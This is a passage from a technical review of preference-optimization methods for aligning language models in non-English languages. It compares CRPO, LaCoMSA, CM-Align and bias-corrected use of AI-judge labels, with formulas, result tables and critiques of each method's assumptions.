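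The paper's main result is that CAPO improved reward accuracy by 16% over DPO. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This comparison favours CAPO because it leaves out the reference model that DPO uses in training.

CAPO assumes that the harmful pairs are noisy or ambiguous. Even with the ratio corrected, the policy's confidence would be a poor indicator of translationese. Kunz and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave machine-translated Swedish a higher probability than the human version in more than half of the pairs. A method that reduces the weight of labels that conflict with the policy, as RW-DPO does, would therefore weaken many labels that correctly favour natural Swedish.

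*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps only the pairs in which a general reward model's preference differs from the labels of a cultural minority, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This makes sense when the labels come from people who know the culture, but if they came from a weak judge, the filter would mostly keep pairs the judge had mislabeled.

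### Ranking English and translated responses together

Cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (August 2026) is the CRPO method that Lee, Kim and colleagues compared with CLO. It adds English responses to each pair instead of discarding doubtful pairs. The researchers used 90% of their 3,000 translated UltraFeedback pairs for training, in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. For a Korean prompt, the ranking loss covers all six comparisons between the four responses (good Korean, good English, bad Korean and bad English, from best to worst):

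$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2+k)}\right)$$

The score $s$ is $\beta$ times the DPO log-ratio, so each term is a DPO loss with its own weight $\Delta$. Each response has a fixed value $G$ (9, 7, 5 and 4 in the order above), and $k$ is the number of places between the two responses in the policy's current ranking. The full training loss weights this ranking loss at 0.2 and ordinary fine-tuning on the good Korean response at 0.8.

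Lee and colleagues chose the values so that quality would count for more than language, but the resulting weights sometimes favor language. When the policy already ranks the responses in the right order, good and bad Korean are two places apart, and their comparison has a weight of 4 × 0.131, or about 0.52. Good Korean and good English are one place apart, and that comparison has a weight of 2 × 0.369, or about 0.74.

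The table gives win rates against a model with only ordinary fine-tuning, as judged by gpt-5-chat.

| Language | Llama 2: DPO | CRPO | Llama 3: DPO | CRPO | Mistral: DPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 58.5 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Indonesian | 58.9 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| Korean | 55.4 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 52.9 | 63.7 |
| Swahili | 38.1 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 52.0 |
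| Bengali | 35.7 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 55.7 | 24.6 | 48.6 |

CRPO beat DPO in all 15 cases. In Swahili and Bengali, DPO always did worse than fine-tuning alone, and CRPO did worse than fine-tuning alone in three of six cases. Part of the Swahili gain may come from the model answering in Swahili more often. When the researchers ranked bad Swahili responses above good English ones, Llama 3's Swahili win rate rose further, to 67.1%, but the equivalent change lowered its win rate in the other four languages.

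CRPO assumes that the English label is correct and remains correct after translation. Four of its six comparisons repeat that label, and the other two concern only the language. If a Korean reader would prefer the rejected response, for instance because the chosen email addresses a professor by first name, CRPO reinforces the wrong label.

The evaluation has a related weakness, because gpt-5-chat both translated the training responses and judged the results. CRPO raised the probability of the translated chosen responses more than DPO did, so a judge that favours its own wording would favour CRPO.

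In other tests, CRPO's gain over DPO was smaller in some languages. On Belebele, whose questions were translated by people, Llama 3's accuracy in Korean was 68.7% with CRPO and 57.6% with DPO, but in Swahili it was 49.2% and 47.6%. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the CRPO model's Swahili answers much higher than the DPO model's (1.12 against −0.21), but their Korean answers about the same (0.91 against 0.87).

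### A reward from inside the model

*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, March 2026) labels pairs using a reward taken from the policy's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a text. In the middle layers, texts with the same meaning tend to have similar representations even when they are in different languages. The method uses neither a translation system nor a separate judge to label pairs.

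The policy answers each prompt ten times in German and ten times in English. The first part of the reward for a German response $y$ is its average cosine similarity to the English responses $e_i$ at layer 15:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\cos\big(h_{15}(y),\,h_{15}(e_i)\big)$$

An English answer to the German prompt would score very well on this measure. The second part therefore checks the last layer, where representations differ more by language. It compares the response with the average representations of German and English text, $c_{\text{de}}$ and $c_{\text{en}}$:

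$$\phi(y) = \cos\big(h_{31}(y),c_{\text{de}}\big) - \cos\big(h_{31}(y),c_{\text{en}}\big), \qquad R(y) = \sigma\big(0.5\,[\phi(y) - r(y)]\big)\,r(y)$$

Suppose a German response has $r$ = 0.8 and $\phi$ = 0.3, while an English one has $r$ = 0.9 and $\phi$ = −0.3. Their rewards are 0.35 and 0.32, so the German response ranks higher despite its lower similarity.

The researchers trained a Llama 3 model on 3,000 prompts with two rounds of DPO. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding, which scores responses against the English prompt, started from the same model.

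| Language | Before | Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | LaCoMSA without the language check | LaCoMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.2 | 21.2 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 18.6 |
| Russian | 11.1 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| German | 10.2 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| French | 11.6 | 17.1 | 1.4 | 18.6 |

Without the language check, the policy switched to English, and by the second round only 0.4% of its answers to German prompts were in German. With the check, that share rose from 73% before training to 87%. This increase explains only part of the gain in win rate on German prompts. Even if answers in the wrong language never won, the win rate among answers in German would have risen from about 14% to 21%.

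LaCoMSA's lead over implicit cross-lingual rewarding depends on correcting win rates for length. After two rounds, its average win rate was slightly higher than the other method's with the correction (19.1% against 18.2%) but much lower without it (19.4% against 26.4%).

LaCoMSA assumes that the main errors are answers that differ in meaning from the English ones and answers in the wrong language. One of its evaluations can give a high score even when most answers are in the wrong language. On a set of conversation prompts in Russian, GPT-4o gave the version without the language check 8.18 out of 10 after one round and the full method 7.96, although only 30% of the first version's answers were in Russian. The win rates are more informative because GPT-4's instructions for them said that an answer should match the language of the prompt.

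### Is closeness to English itself a bias?

A response's closeness to an English answer is a useful signal when the two share the same facts, but it can also reflect shared cultural assumptions, in which case favoring it introduces bias.

The maths experiments in *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) show how much the measure matters. The researchers assumed that earlier methods suffered from wrong English references. Their method samples 30 English solutions and uses the most common final answer as the reference. In other languages, it chooses a solution with that answer and rejects one without it, dropping the prompt if all the solutions agree.

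For Llama 3.2 3B, voting raised the accuracy of the English references from 81.0% to 90.8%. Training on the resulting pairs raised average accuracy over ten languages from 58.8% to 65.1%, close to the 65.8% reached with an answer key.

The researchers then kept the same references but selected solutions by similarity of meaning, measured with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Accuracy fell to 57.8%, lower than before training. Two similar solutions can still reach different answers. CM-Align uses this kind of similarity for general instructions, which have no final answer to compare. An automatic comparison with GPT-3.5 favoured the trained model more often than the original (42.8% against 33.6%).

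Rewarding similarity to English answers can also penalize a correct local answer. If the English answers about a neighbour's funeral in Osaka all suggest flowers, LaCoMSA may give a lower reward to a Japanese response that suggests money in an envelope. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss culturally grounded meanings, and they tested only European languages.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, found this kind of loss with other methods. They tested four ways of bringing other languages closer to English in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some questions had the same answer everywhere, while others, such as what the emergency number is, depended on the country, which the model had to infer from the language of the question.

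On average over six languages, every method improved answers to general questions and worsened answers to local ones. Training the middle layers to represent translations similarly gave the largest general gain, 2.3 points. CLO, which trains the model to prefer a translated answer over the same answer in English, gained 1.9 points on general questions but lost 3.4 on local ones, usually the largest local loss of any method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same translated data lowered local scores the least, so translated data alone doesn't explain CLO's loss. Adjusting the middle and deeper layers separately improved both scores but didn't remove the trade-off.

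The test counts Spain's answer as correct for Spanish, so some of the "wrong" answers might suit a user in Mexico. It also didn't include LaCoMSA. But the test still gives good reason to doubt that closeness to English is a neutral measure of quality, and Zhang and colleagues designed DIBJudge to keep a similar measure from influencing its verdicts.

### What a few hundred native judgements can add

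Native speakers' judgements can reveal a bias in labels that a judge model gives with high confidence, but adding those judgements to a large synthetic set does little to correct it. Suppose 10,000 German pairs each contain a formal and an informal note. The judge prefers the informal note in 80% of pairs, while native speakers would prefer it in 30%. The share of labels favouring the informal note minus the share favouring the formal one is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the judge and would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for native speakers. Adding 500 native labels to the 10,000 synthetic ones reduces this difference only from 0.6 to 0.55.

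Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the human label. The judge also labels the $n$ human-labelled pairs, so the second sum measures how much the loss changes when its labels replace the human ones. The weight $w$ corrects for responses that came from a different generator. In the German example, the estimated bias is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, and subtracting it changes the push from 0.6 to −0.4, as native speakers would want.

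The correction doesn't depend on the judge's confidence or require knowing the bias in advance. Xia and colleagues report better results than simple mixing on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, though some of these tasks used a model instead of human labellers.

Annotating pairs in one language takes a moderate amount of work. In the Norwegian fluency study, each annotator spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. At that rate, 500 judgements would take one person 25 to 33 hours. CARE improved cultural answers with fewer than 2,000 pairs per language rated by native speakers.

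This method has limited reach because a developer needs new judgements for every language, and a small sample contains few examples of any one problem. If only 5% of pairs involve a choice between formal and informal address, 500 judgements include about 25 of them. The estimated share of people who prefer the informal version then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the large bias in the example but not a small one. Some damage is easier to prevent than to repair. For instance, selective translation avoids damaging code by leaving it in its original form.

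Developers can get more from a limited labeling budget by choosing which pairs people label. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a way to pick the comparisons that best separate people's preferences from an LLM judge's bias. In tests on archived Chatbot Arena votes, the method's advantage tended to be larger when the preferences and the bias were harder to tell apart.

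The human labels also have to be sound. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to combine several judges' scores to match human ratings. The model tolerated some noise in those ratings, but when half were systematically distorted, it explained less than 40% of the variation in preferences. A few raters from one city or generation could introduce a similar distortion, and a correction based on their labels would pass it on to every synthetic pair.
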